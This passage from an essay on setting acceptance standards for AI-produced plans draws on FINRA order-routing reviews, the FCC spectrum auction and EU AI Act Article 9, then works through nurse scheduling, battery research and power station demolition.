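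Brokers that don't review every order must review their results at least once a quarter, separately for each security and type of order. If another market has been giving materially better results, the broker must start using it or justify not doing so. *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) points out that the comparison can't be limited to markets the broker already uses. A broker therefore can't pass the review by comparing a few poor markets with one another.

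The standard is stricter when the broker has a conflict of interest. If it fills a customer's order from its own stock of shares, past FINRA guidance calls for a review of each order. In the 2026 notice, FINRA asks whether to keep that requirement and whether brokers need guidance on using AI to decide where orders go. An overseer could likewise check every plan from a planner that might profit, and only a sample of plans from one with nothing to gain.

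### Fast checks in the spectrum auction

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the airwaves to mobile phone companies. Stations that stayed on air had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. Finding exactly the cheapest set of stations to buy out was too hard at a national scale, so the auction relied on the simpler question of whether the stations staying on air could fit into the remaining channels.

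The commission offered each station a high price and lowered it in rounds, and stations could leave the auction and stay on air. Before each cut to a station's price, software looked for a way to fit that station into the remaining channels alongside all those already staying. If it found one, the price could fall. If it proved that none existed, or ran out of time, the price stopped falling and the commission bought the station out at that price.

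The commission therefore always had a channel plan that anyone could check, but it never had to show that it had bought the cheapest set of stations. Because it treated "don't know" as "no", a slow search could waste money but couldn't cause interference. An overseer can use the same rule whenever wrongly approving a plan is much worse than paying too much.

### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including some that help run electricity supplies. Providers must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

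The Act doesn't give a general figure for acceptable risk, so the provider has to decide what is acceptable and defend that decision. The British test is more definite because it specifies what an employer must compare the risk with. Article 9 also applies to the AI system rather than to each plan it produces, so a grid operator that buys a compliant system still has to decide whether to demolish the power station.

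### A weekly staff schedule

Suppose an AI system plans shifts for thirty nurses at a cost of $50,000 a week. The ward manager knows the objective, can correct most mistakes within days and makes the same decision every week. A suitable standard is that the schedule meets every requirement and costs no more than 2% above a proven lower bound on the cost. The ward would then overspend by at most about $980 a week, or $51,000 a year, and delaying the schedule to prove that it is the best would rarely be worthwhile.

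The manager should ask for the result of each test and an argument for the bound that can be checked. The manager should also recalculate the cost. Every quarter, another planner could schedule some of the same weeks so that the two schedules can be compared, much as brokers compare markets.

Some requirements need a stricter standard than the rest of the schedule. If each shift needs a nurse who can operate a ventilator, a schedule that is good on average can still endanger a patient on the one night without such a nurse. The manager should check that requirement on every schedule and again after every swap.

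If nurses keep swapping shifts after the schedule comes out, the objective or the requirements probably omit something they care about. If schedules regularly arrive late because the planner is still trying to close the last 1% of the gap, the standard is too strict.

### A year of battery research

The battery company can't fully write down its objective, and it won't repeat the decision often enough to learn from averages. But it can stop a poor programme after a few months, and missing a much better idea could cost more than funding a bad one. It should set a threshold for expected value, insist on the safety requirements, compare proposals from sources with different approaches, and fund the programme in stages.

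The company should ask for a second, independent evaluation of the winning proposal and a list of the alternatives considered, with the reason for rejecting each. The planner should also state in advance which results after three months would show that the programme isn't working, because otherwise almost any result could be used to justify continuing.

If the company is willing to accept a 75% chance of failure but its last ten programmes all succeeded, it is probably turning down risky programmes that are worth funding. It should also worry if programmes keep meeting their targets while the expected price of the battery stays the same, because the targets have probably stopped measuring what the company wants.

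### Demolishing a power station

Suppose a planner recommends demolishing an old power station and relying on batteries and a new transmission line. The grid operator can't undo the demolition, will make this decision only once, and could lose a hundred times what it hopes to gain. The operator should require strong evidence that the plan is acceptable and give much less weight to whether it is the cheapest. As in British safety law, the planner should have to explain why the burden of each further precaution anyone can name would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

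The operator should ask for simulations of severe winters and simultaneous faults, with the main assumptions varied, and pay an independent team to look for conditions under which the plan fails. The team should also look for missing requirements. For example, the old station might be one of the few that can restart the grid after a total blackout, a role that wouldn't appear in records of normal operation.

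The best evidence may come from making the plan reversible for a while. The operator could switch the station off but keep it ready for two winters. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the plan has a fatal flaw, and that two winters would reveal half of such flaws in time. Waiting would avoid an average loss of $5 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify waiting if it cost $4 million, but not if it cost $8 million. Even at $8 million, the cost would be 1.6 times the benefit, which would hardly count as gross disproportion when the possible loss is so large.

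Before a blackout happens, the operator should look for signs that its standard is too weak, such as engineers discovering a requirement that nobody had tested, or staff needing the old station during the first cold spell. A period without blackouts is weak evidence that the standard is strong enough. Even ten winters without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly blackout chances above about 26%.

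The standard can also be too strict. If reviewers keep ordering studies that don't change anyone's estimate of the risk, the operator keeps paying to run an ageing station that may be getting more likely to fail.
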